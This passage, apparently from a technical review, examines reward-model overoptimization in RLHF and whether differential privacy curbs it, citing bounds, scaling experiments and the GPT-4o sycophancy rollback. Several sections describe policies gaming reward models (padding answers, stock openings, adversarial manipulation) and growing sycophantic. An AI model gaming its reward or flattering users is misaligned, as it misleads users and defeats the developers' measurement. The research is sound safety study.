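The worst case is a reward model whose errors are almost entirely among its own top-ranked responses. To reach 2.0 at n = 64, it would overrate the top-ranked response by 3.9 points, the one at the 95th percentile by 0.16, and the median one by almost nothing. The example with caveats seems less contrived and comes just as close to its limit. Its error on ordinary responses is 0.14 and C is about 197 at a thousand draws, so the bound is 0.14 × 14, or about 2 points, which is how much the model actually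 overrates the responses it selects.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, put the same idea in terms of the correlation ρ between proxy and true reward under the reference policy. With both gains measured in standard deviations, they prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) × (C − 1)))

Suppose the reward model is excellent, with a ρ of 0.9, and the proxy rewards follow a normal distribution. The formula then guarantees a true gain of 0.59 standard deviations with four draws, but none with 64. In their language-model experiment, a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. The two rewards were correlated under the reference policy, whose true reward was 16.4. Reinforcement learning lowered the median true reward to 9.2 without a penalty and raised it to 16.8 with the best-tuned KL penalty.

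### Where privacy and its noise come in

Differential privacy acts only on the second factor, the error on ordinary responses, and it pushes that factor in both directions. To see how, score each prediction by the squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual choice, recorded as 1 or 0. People are unpredictable, so even a perfect reward model has some average loss. Then

squared error in the predicted probabilities = (training loss − perfect model's loss) + (fresh loss − training loss)

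The second bracket is the generalization gap, which privacy caps. The first contains the training loss, which the noise raises.

Suppose a perfect model would have a loss of 0.20. An overfitted model has a training loss of 0.05 and a loss of 0.30 on fresh data, so its squared error is (0.05 − 0.20) + (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.10. Private training at ε = 0.1 limits the expected gap between the two losses to 0.05. If the noise leaves the training loss at 0.22, the expected squared error is at most 0.07, which is an improvement. If the noise raises the training loss to 0.26, the limit is 0.11, and there may be no improvement. Optimization then magnifies the remaining error, and the factor of 5.7 for best-of-64 applies equally to errors from privacy noise and errors from memorizing accidents of the training data.

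The general theorem is also too weak to guarantee the error of 0.35 that the calculation started from. Suppose that the true rewards of any two answers to a prompt differ by at most 2, and that the model's rewards do too. Converting probabilities back into rewards then shows that an error of 0.35 per response requires a squared error in the probabilities of at most 0.0027. Even if the first bracket were zero, the theorem would guarantee this only at an ε of about 0.005. A real reward model may well have a smaller error than the theorem guarantees, but the theorem would not explain why.

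All this assumes that the developer collected comparisons of the reference policy's own responses. If the responses came from other models, the reward model may be less accurate on the reference policy's responses than on those models' responses, even before any optimization.

### The selection bound and the square root of KL

The coverage bound allows for errors that are rare and enormous. If large errors are as scarce as in a normal distribution, a tighter bound applies. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, consider an analyst who computes m estimates from a dataset and reports one of them after seeing them all. Let φᵢ be the ith estimate, μᵢ its true value and T the number of the estimate that the analyst picks. If each estimation error is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, meaning roughly that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution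 with standard deviation σ, then

|average of (φ_T − μ_T)| ≤ σ × √(2 × I(T; φ))

where I(T; φ) is the mutual information between the choice and the estimates. An analyst who settles on an estimate beforehand uses no information, and the bias is zero. One who picks the largest of m independent, normally distributed estimates with equal true values uses ln m nats, and the bound becomes σ√(2 ln m), which is nearly exact for large m.

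Best-of-n is a selection of this kind, with the proxy rewards as the estimates. For 64 equally good responses whose scores have independent normal errors with standard deviation 0.35, the bound limits the average overestimate of the selected response's reward to 1.0.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, trace the link between reward gains and the square root of KL divergence back to this bound. Mutual information is itself an average KL divergence, between the distribution of the choice once the estimates are known and its distribution beforehand. The optimized policy and the reference policy stand in the same relation, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Let K be the KL divergence of the optimized policy from the reference policy. A standard inequality for relative entropy gives, for every t > 0,

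average error under π ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The first term falls as t grows and the second rises. The best choice is t = √(2K)/σ, which gives a bound of σ√(2K). For best-of-n, Mroueh proves that K is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.17 at n = 64. An error of 0.35 can then grow to at most 0.88, less than half of what the coverage bound allows.

The same argument limits the proxy reward. If its values under the reference policy are sub-Gaussian, no optimization method can raise its average by more than σ√(2K). *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives an exact formula for the ideal penalized policy's gain, which depends on the KL divergences in both directions between that policy and the reference policy. When the rewards are normally distributed, this gain equals the σ√(2K) limit.

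It is a strong assumption that a reward model's errors have thin tails. In the example with caveats, the root-mean-square error is 0.14, but the smallest σ that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition is 0.61, because the score for one answer in 200 is off by 2 points. If the tails are even heavier, the Russo–Zou bound may not apply, and *Dependence Measures Bounding the Exploration Bias for General Measurements* (2016) uses other measures of dependence instead of mutual information.

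Privacy also limits mutual information, but that does not limit this bias, because training a policy involves two selections. First, the training procedure uses the comparisons to select a reward model. Privacy limits the information that passes at this stage, although *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (2016) points out that for a positive δ the limit requires independent records. Then the optimizer uses the reward model to select responses. K measures how strongly it selects, and privacy does not limit K.

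A reward model that ignores its data and assigns random scores is perfectly private. But if its scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.35, it overrates the highest-scoring of 64 equally good responses by 0.82 on average.

### Four ways in which a proxy fails

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four versions of it in 2018, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applied all four to reward models. Capping each comparison's influence affects some of these versions much more than others.

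Regressional Goodhart is selection on noise. If the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent normal noise, then the expected true gain is a fixed fraction of the proxy gain,

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

If the true reward has a variance of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.35, 89% of any gain in the reward model's score is a gain in true reward. A cap on each comparison's influence is most likely to help with this kind of error, because some of the noise comes from accidents in single comparisons. But privacy also requires adding random noise, and if that raises the total standard deviation to 0.7, the share drops to 67%. The true reward never falls in this model, however, so regressional Goodhart alone can't explain overoptimization that makes the policy worse.

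Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. Optimization leads the policy to responses unlike any in the training data, where a relation that held in that data no longer holds. If longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, the reward model may extend the rule to answers of any length. Gao and colleagues report that optimized policies in related experiments wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. A cap on each comparison's influence helps only if the faulty rule rests on a handful of unusual comparisons, like the four with caveats. When thousands of ordinary comparisons support the rule and the model extrapolates it too far, each comparison already had little influence without the cap.

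In causal Goodhart, the proxy relies on a feature that is correlated with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, so the reward model rewards length and the policy learns to pad its answers. This correlation will appear in any new sample from the same source, so limiting the influence of single comparisons, as differential privacy does, won't remove it.

In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues considered their GPT-3-based models too weak for this and warned against extending their results to stronger models. The privacy guarantee holds against any adversary, but it protects only the comparisons. A policy can find flaws in the reward model without identifying the comparisons that caused them.

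### A preference that most annotators share

Gao and colleagues ran experiments in which a large "gold" reward model both labelled every comparison and served as the standard of success, so the labels could not be biased relative to that standard. They call this the study's main limitation, because human choices can differ from what people really want.

Suppose 60% of annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the longer answer gets a bonus of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. A developer counts how often the longer answer won in 10,000 such comparisons. The count will be about 6,000, with a standard deviation of 49 from sampling. Laplace noise for ε = 0.1 adds an average error of only 10, so the private estimate of the bonus is almost as accurate as the non-private one.

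Randomized response at ε = 0.1 flips nearly half the labels, so detecting the shared bias takes more comparisons. After correction for the flips, the share estimated from 10,000 comparisons has a standard error of 10 percentage points, about as large as the bias. With a million comparisons, the standard error falls to one point and the bias is easy to detect. A private learner therefore misses a shared bias only when it has too little data, and it then also misses genuine preferences of the same strength.

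Optimization amplifies the bonus for longer answers. If the reference policy gives the longer and the shorter answer equally often, the optimal policy with a KL penalty of β = 1 gives the longer one 60% of the time, matching the annotators. At β = 0.1, the odds of the longer answer rise to 1.5¹⁰, so the policy gives it 98% of the time. Even if padding made the longer answer 0.3 points worse, this policy would still choose it about three times in four. The generalization gap stays near zero in all these cases.

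Sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false, can arise the same way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis of human preference data by Sharma and colleagues. After controlling for truthfulness and other qualities, the analysis found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. Shapira and colleagues then assume unlimited comparisons, which removes overfitting, and ask when the reward model will favour agreement.

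Under the Bradley–Terry model, the answer depends on the average log-odds, for each prompt, that people prefer a response that agrees with the user's false belief to one that corrects it. The average is taken over every pair of agreeing and correcting responses. The reward model favours agreement on average exactly when this number is positive. It can be negative even if people prefer the agreeing response in most pairs. For example, if agreeing responses win nine pairs in ten by 55 to 45 and lose the tenth by 95 to 5, the average is −0.11, and the reward model favours correction. When the number is positive, light optimization makes the policy more sycophantic, unless it already agrees always or never.

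To see how common the problem is, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made the policy more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the difference in average reward predicted. The test does not show how much of that difference came from the annotators, because the reward models also have errors from finite training data and other sources.

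Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, since people may favour responses that match their own beliefs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) instead examines bias from changes in the rater's state, which can distort judgements unrelated to agreement.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began rolling it back on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

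Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI did not measure how much each change contributed. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The users who gave these ratings had written the prompts themselves, and Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce the most sycophancy.

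A lack of data is an unlikely explanation. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, though OpenAI does not report how many ratings it used. If a million users each contributed one rating, the noise in a private count at ε = 0.1 would be negligible.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI also A/B tested it on a small group of fresh users, who seemed to like it. Most of the company's other evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. The fresh users liked the same thing as the users whose ratings had trained the model, so comparing training data with fresh data could not have exposed the sycophancy.

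## How much overoptimization comes from having too few comparisons?

Capping the influence of each comparison can only reduce errors that come from having a limited number of comparisons. To find out how much these errors contribute to overoptimization, researchers vary the number of comparisons, keep everything else fixed, and measure how the true reward changes as they optimize.

### Early evidence from human labelers

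Stiennon and colleagues observed overoptimization with human judges in 2020. They trained several summarization policies against the same reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, the labelers' ratings fell increasingly short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually people liked the higher-scoring summaries less.

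"Learning to summarize from human feedback" suggests that overoptimization occurred because the reward model had limited capacity, had seen few comparisons, and had seen only a narrow range of summaries. The experiment could not separate these causes. In tests with 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, doubling the data raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When labelers improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

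### Replacing people with a gold model

Human judgements are too expensive for large experiments of this kind, so Gao and colleagues used their 6-billion-parameter gold model instead. In each pair of responses, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They generated 100,000 comparisons, set aside 10% for validation, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized against each proxy with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning.

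One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten draws, a 12-million-parameter proxy selected "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, it selected an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, and at 30,000 draws the gold score for this one was back up to 0.55. Averages over many questions follow smooth curves. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, the gain in gold score is

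best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly further optimization erodes it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 draws, and the formula then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

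With the data fixed at 90,000 comparisons, larger proxies had a smaller β and withstood more optimization. The number of comparisons therefore can't explain all the overoptimization, even in an experiment without human bias. The policy's size made little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimized about as much as one with 1.2 billion.

Next they varied the amount of data and found that more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size had a validation loss close to that of random guessing. Above this threshold all of them improved, the larger ones generally faster. Gao and colleagues warn that the threshold may be peculiar to their setup, because other experiments at OpenAI had found that larger models need less data to start improving.

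### Four passes over the same comparisons

The threshold could have come from a minimum number of training steps, since a reward model trained on fewer comparisons also takes fewer steps and may need a certain number to learn. To test this, Gao and colleagues trained some reward models for four passes over 2,000 comparisons and others for one pass over 8,000, so that both groups took the same number of steps.

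| Training data | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 |

Random guessing has a loss of 0.693. The extra comparisons substantially raised the gold score after optimization, while the three extra passes did not change it.

This is evidence against memorization as the main cause of the poor results with little data. Each extra pass gives every comparison another chance to change the reward model's parameters, so if the model had been fitting accidental features of single comparisons, four passes should have made it worse. The small dataset seems to have lacked information about which responses the gold model scores higher, and limiting each comparison's influence can't supply that information.

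However, the test covers only a narrow case. The reward models had learned almost nothing from 2,000 comparisons, so they may not have memorized much either. Developers usually train on tens of thousands of comparisons. The labels also contained no mistakes, because they always favored the response with the higher gold-model score. A model that memorized them was memorizing correct answers, whereas human labels also reflect misclicks and passing moods.

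### When one comparison is enough to mislead

In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) trained reward models on noisy labels, and the models began to overfit after one or two passes through the data. The labels came from a gold model with 6 billion parameters. Each was drawn at random with the Bradley–Terry probability, so the worse response sometimes won. The reward models had 125 million to 3 billion parameters.

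They give an example in which answer A has a true reward of 1 and answers B and C have a true reward of 0. The dataset compares A with B 1,000 times and A with C only once. C wins that single comparison with probability 27%. If it does, C's learned reward lead over A grows without limit as training continues, because the logistic loss never reaches zero. A policy optimized against the resulting reward model always gives answer C and earns a true reward of 0.

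Differential privacy is well suited to this case. Under pure privacy with ε = 0.1, the result of the comparison between A and C can change the probability that the policy chooses C by a factor of at most 1.11. Without privacy, a fully trained policy always chooses C if C wins the comparison and never chooses it if C loses. The drawback is that if C really were the best answer, a private procedure would have to largely ignore the only evidence for it.

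Stopping training early has a similar effect without adding noise. Zhu and colleagues show that after one training step from equal scores, each answer's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the example, this difference is about 460 for A and 1 for C, so A stays far ahead. They use this result to explain why training reward models for only one or two passes works well. A private method therefore has to improve on early stopping, which already limits the effect of rare comparisons.

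Early stopping did not prevent overoptimization in Zhu and colleagues' language-model experiment. For each method, they kept the version of the reward model with the lowest validation loss, before overfitting became visible. The gold reward still fell after a few thousand steps of reinforcement learning against the reward model trained in the ordinary way. They attribute the problem to random variation in the preference data but accept that bias may contribute.

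In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used public models to reproduce Gao and colleagues' trend with data size. Label errors also mattered in their experiments. With best-of-n, they found overoptimization hard to see, even at 12,500 draws, until they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons.

### How the true reward grows with data

Gao and colleagues did not find a formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the best achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

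√min(log M, K)

While K is smaller than log M, more optimization helps. Beyond that point the data set the limit.

Their proof imagines a large pool of responses whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The developer studies M comparisons, then receives a prompt and picks a suitable response. The limit from optimization, σ√(2K), follows from the same inequality as the σ√(2K) bound on a reward model's error. The limit from data takes four steps:

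1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses.
2. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average.
3. Only a share p of the compared responses suit the prompt, which leaves at most 2pM useful candidates on average.
4. Suppose the developer somehow knew the true reward of every candidate. The gain would still be no more than the best candidate's lead over the average response, and for normally distributed rewards the expected lead is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

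At p = 0.01, this limit is 2.3σ for 600 comparisons and 4.2σ for 300,000. Doubling the data to 600,000 raises it only to 4.3σ. Because step 4 assumes the developer knows the candidates perfectly, the limit applies to every way of training a reward model, private or not.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can come close to this limit by comparing every pair within a smaller set of responses. In that proof, the proxy reward is the average true reward given the data, so the average proxy reward equals the average true reward for any policy, however hard the developer optimizes. An ideal learner in this model therefore never overoptimizes in the sense of making the policy worse, though its gain levels off when the information runs out.

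Having too few comparisons has two effects. It limits how high the true reward can get, whatever the training method. It also makes the true reward fall afterward if an ordinary reward model is too confident about responses on which it has little evidence. Capping the influence of each comparison might reduce this fall.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from Arena, a public dataset of chatbot comparisons, and made 300 pairs of responses for each. The training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and each proxy saw its data once. For every proxy, they then tried best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 draws and recorded the highest average gold reward. Four formulas, each with two adjustable constants, fit the results for the smallest proxy as follows:

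| Growth with the number of comparisons M | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results clearly favour slow, logarithmic growth. Statistical tests favour including the square root in the formula for the two larger proxies, but the results don't show whether it belongs there for the smallest. The pattern also held when random noise changed a third of the labels, though the fit was somewhat looser.

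Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about memorization. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, so the smallest set covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. They also chose n by looking at the gold reward, which real developers can't see, so the fits describe the height of the peak but not how far the reward falls beyond it.

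They advise letting the KL divergence grow in proportion to log M. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is about ln n − 1, so if it rises one for one with ln M, a developer with twice as many comparisons can take about twice as many draws. The right starting point depends on p, which nobody knows for a real dataset. If noise hides some of the information in the comparisons, the developer should presumably optimize less, as with a smaller dataset.

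### Does a lower validation loss make a reward model safer?

Bounding the generalization gap helps limit overoptimization only if a reward model with lower loss on fresh data is also harder to exploit.

Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two reward models with the same validation loss would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of the model size and amount of data used to reach that loss. They compared validation losses with gold scores after best-of-1,000 sampling and described the results as weak evidence for the hypothesis.

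Coste and colleagues found that differences in reward models' validation losses did not predict which models the policy would exploit. They trained five reward models with 44 million parameters on the same comparisons, without label errors. Only the random seeds differed, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. The validation losses differed slightly, but the policy did not overoptimize the model with the highest loss, while it did overoptimize some with lower losses.

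The two findings are compatible. Gao and colleagues compared models ranging from nearly useless to well trained, and mostly averaged the results over several seeds, while Coste and colleagues compared individual models of nearly equal quality. Validation loss can help identify a bad reward model without showing which of several similar ones is safest. Differential privacy would probably help if it removed severe overfitting, but a slightly lower validation loss doesn't guarantee less overoptimization.

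The five models also used identical data, so the differences between them came from randomness in training. The comparisons leave the scores of unusual responses largely undetermined, so those scores depend partly on the random seed. Limiting each comparison's influence doesn't remove this error, and private training adds more randomness.

### Errors that more comparisons do not remove

With human preference data, some of the reward model's error is systematic. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) separates systematic error from the error due to limited data in a setting where the learner doesn't fully observe the situation that people are judging. Leaving out constants, the error in the learned reward is at most

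1/√N + b/√ζ + √ζ

where N is the number of comparisons, b measures the learner's mistakes about the situation, and ζ is the strength of regularization, a pull towards small parameters that keeps the estimate stable. Four times as many comparisons halve the first term and leave the other two unchanged. Stronger regularization reduces the effect of the learner's mistakes, but it adds a bias of its own. In a small simulation, the error fell as N grew, in line with the first term.

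The Bradley–Terry model can cause errors that persist even with unlimited comparisons. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four responses to a user who holds a false belief. Responses a and b agree with the belief, while c and d correct it. People prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time, and c to b 64% of the time, a cycle that no set of scores can represent. On average, the log-odds of people's choices favour agreement by about 0.32, but the best Bradley–Terry fit to unlimited data favours correction by about 0.07. In this example, the error happens to work against sycophancy.

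Labeling conditions can also shift many choices in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* considers a change in raters' condition that raises the chance of preferring some response from 50% to 53%. If this happens throughout a class of prompts, the reward model learns an advantage of 0.12 points, which optimization amplifies as it does the bonus for longer answers.

Some errors come from the language model that developers start from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same comparisons. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the model based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while the one based on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom".

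To see whether more data would remove such differences, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama with identical settings and between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons. The gap between the two was widest early in training and narrowed with more data, until they were close on the values tested after roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000. A large gap also remained between another group's Gemma and Llama reward models after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that group used a training method designed to preserve features of the original language model.

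A reward model can keep biases inherited from its starting model when there are too few comparisons to override them. More comparisons reduce this error, but it doesn't come from memorizing them. Private training limits how much each comparison can move the reward model away from its starting point, so it would probably preserve more of the inherited bias.

Good reward models also have familiar biases. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality reward models, including the best available, and found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They also found biases related to the order of answers and the styles of particular language models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of its evaluations, which tested for biases such as favouring jargon and vagueness.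 The paper looks for the source of these biases in the training data of widely used reward models.

### Adding comparisons aimed at known exploits

A developer can also find out what a policy exploits and collect comparisons that penalize it. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tried this for a policy that acts as a clinical counselor. Their reward model had learned from about 30,000 comparisons based on psychologists' annotations. As they optimized the policy against it, the reward kept rising, but the policy's score on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60% of its replies to held-out prompts began with "Okay", up from almost none.

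A second language model had compiled a list of such habits during training. Baldo and colleagues used this list to build about 15,000 new comparisons. In each, the preferred response showed none of the habits and had a high score from the original reward model, while the rejected response showed at least one. They retrained the reward model on the old and new comparisons. Its accuracy on test comparisons hardly changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they optimized a policy against the new reward model, the benchmark result again rose and then fell, and the policy now exploited mostly different habits.

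Adding 50% more data aimed at known faults did not stop the policy from exploiting others. However, the new pairs were not fresh human judgements. The original reward model helped select the preferred responses, so its other errors could pass into the new data. The experiment also doesn't show whether the new exploits came from a few odd comparisons, a pattern across thousands, or responses that the data did not cover.

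### How much room is left for a cap on single comparisons?

None of these experiments measures the share of overoptimization that a cap could remove. To measure it, researchers would have to take a habit that a policy exploits, delete the few comparisons that contribute most to the habit's reward, retrain, and check whether the exploit disappears. Theory doesn't provide the number either. Liu and colleagues list how optimization amplifies reward errors among the most important open problems in the statistics of RLHF.

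The evidence suggests that differential privacy would reduce overoptimization less than more data would. When Gao and colleagues quadrupled the number of comparisons, the reward model learned the gold model's preferences better everywhere. Capping each comparison's influence makes the reward model rely less on weak evidence, but it adds no new evidence, and the noise added for privacy hides part of the existing evidence. The gain from quadrupling the data is therefore not an estimate of what privacy could achieve.

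A cap on each comparison's influence can help most when the labels are noisy, some kinds of response appear in only a few comparisons, and the developer trains for several passes. A single mistaken choice can then create a large false reward, as in Zhu and colleagues' example. Training for one pass over a large, varied dataset already removes much of this risk. Overoptimization can still be severe, but more of it will come from gaps in the data, the starting model and preferences that many annotators share, which a cap does not remove.

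## What does it cost to train on comparisons privately, and does overoptimization fall?

Private training makes a reward model less accurate, by an amount that depends mainly on where the noise is added. Under local privacy, a computer flips some of the annotators' choices before the developer sees them. Under central privacy, the developer holds the true comparisons and adds noise during training. Local privacy requires less trust in the developer but destroys far more information.

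### What flipped labels are worth

Suppose 60% of people prefer the longer of two answers. At ε = 1, randomized response flips 27% of the labels, so the longer answer wins only 54.6% of the recorded comparisons. Its lead over an even split shrinks from 10 percentage points to 4.6, while the sampling error stays about the same. A developer who knows the flip rate can divide the 4.6 points by 0.46 to recover the original 10, but this makes the sampling error 2.2 times as large. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of comparisons, so restoring the original precision takes 4.7 times as many comparisons.

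This explains the factor ((e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1))² by which randomized response reduces the effective number of comparisons. As an illustration, take 100,000 comparisons and correct for the flips:

| ε | Labels flipped | Worth, if people are evenly split | Worth, if people split 88 to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 58,000 | 37,000 |
| 1 | 27% | 21,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 6,000 | 2,600 |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 250 | 100 |

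The usual formula gives the third column, which is the best case. Flips do more damage when people nearly agree, because the few dissenting choices then carry a lot of information and the flips make them hard to detect.

Under the √log M law, ignoring its constants, going from 100,000 comparisons to 21,000 reduces the best achievable gain in true reward by only about 7%. But at ε = 0.1, only 250 comparisons remain, far fewer than the roughly 2,000 that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to learn anything useful.

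Wu and colleagues extend this analysis from the reward model to the policy. They score a policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty, and measure its shortfall from the best possible policy. With n comparisons and an ε of at most 1, their method keeps the shortfall to the order of

1/((e^ε − 1)² × n)

apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the problem. They also prove that no method restricted to locally private labels can improve on this rate in the worst case. The bound is proportional to 1/β as well, so a developer who halves the KL penalty needs twice as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

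### Adding the noise during training

Central privacy is much cheaper in theory. Cho and Sun analyse a reward model with a frozen body and d trainable parameters, protecting the whole comparison rather than just the label. For a fixed β, the policy's shortfall is at most of the order of

d/n + d/(n²ε²)

The first term is the ordinary error from finite data, and the second is the error that privacy adds. The second is 1/(nε²) times the first, so with 100,000 comparisons at ε = 0.1, privacy adds about 0.1% to the shortfall. Flipping labels at the same ε instead multiplies the shortfall by about 400. The formula omits constants and logarithms, but even if these made the privacy term a hundred times larger, it would add only about 10%.

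Cho and Sun also prove a lower bound. They construct two worlds in which people's preferences differ only on one rare kind of prompt. A private algorithm can't react strongly to the few comparisons that tell these worlds apart, so it must do badly in at least one of them. From this they derive a shortfall that no private algorithm can avoid:

the larger of d/n and min(1/(nε), d/(n²ε²))

The lower bound matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors once n exceeds about d/ε. For smaller datasets the two bounds differ, so this analysis doesn't determine how much privacy must reduce accuracy.

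The upper bound holds only with a lot of data, however. The number of comparisons, n, must be at least 32L²/λ × ln(d/ρ), where d is the number of features, L is the greatest length of a feature vector, ρ is the allowed failure probability, and λ measures how much the two responses differ along the least informative direction in feature space. Since λ can't exceed 4L²/d, this condition implies n ≥ 8d × ln(d/ρ). For the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B and a failure probability of 5%, that means at least 370,000 comparisons.

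In both analyses, privacy only adds error. This result was almost inevitable, because both assume that the reward model can represent the true reward and bound the error when there is enough data to learn it. Any benefit from privacy would have to appear when a flexible model fits chance patterns in a small dataset.

### The cost in practice

In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) protect preference labels in direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. In *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) protect all of a user's labels together. The table compares their results with those of Wu and colleagues, Cho and Sun, and *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, whose models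 predict typical answers to the World Values Survey. Accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons that a model ranks correctly.

| Study | Training data and model | Unit protected | ε | Private result | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 38,821 comparisons, Llama-3.2-1B | One label | 0.1; 0.5; 2 | Win rate 53.0%; 55.4%; 60.7% | 70.4% |
| Jiang and colleagues | About 161,000 comparisons, Qwen2.5-3B | One label | 0.5; 1 | Accuracy 59.4%; 63.6% | 64.8% |
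| Cho and Sun | 32,000 comparisons, Gemma-2B | One whole comparison | 0.5; 1; 2 | Accuracy 58.9%; 59.4%; 59.7% | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,800 users with 50 records each, Gemma-2-2B | All of a user's labels | 3; 8 | Win rate 39%; 63% | – |
| *Survey Derived Data* | 1,500 survey labels, Qwen3.5-9B | One label | 16 | Error 0.089 | 0.092 |

Wu and colleagues' results don't isolate the effect of privacy, because they trained the private policies with a reward model and reinforcement learning but the non-private policy with DPO. The win rate was 70.4% without privacy and 60.7% at ε = 2. The label flips at ε = 2 leave the equivalent of about 22,500 of the 38,821 comparisons, which seems too many for lost labels alone to explain the drop. The starting model, before any preference training, had a win rate of 53.8%. At ε = 0.5, the labels were equivalent to about 2,300 unflipped ones, and the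 private policy may not have improved on the starting model at all, since chance moves a win rate by about a percentage point on a test set of 2,313 comparisons.

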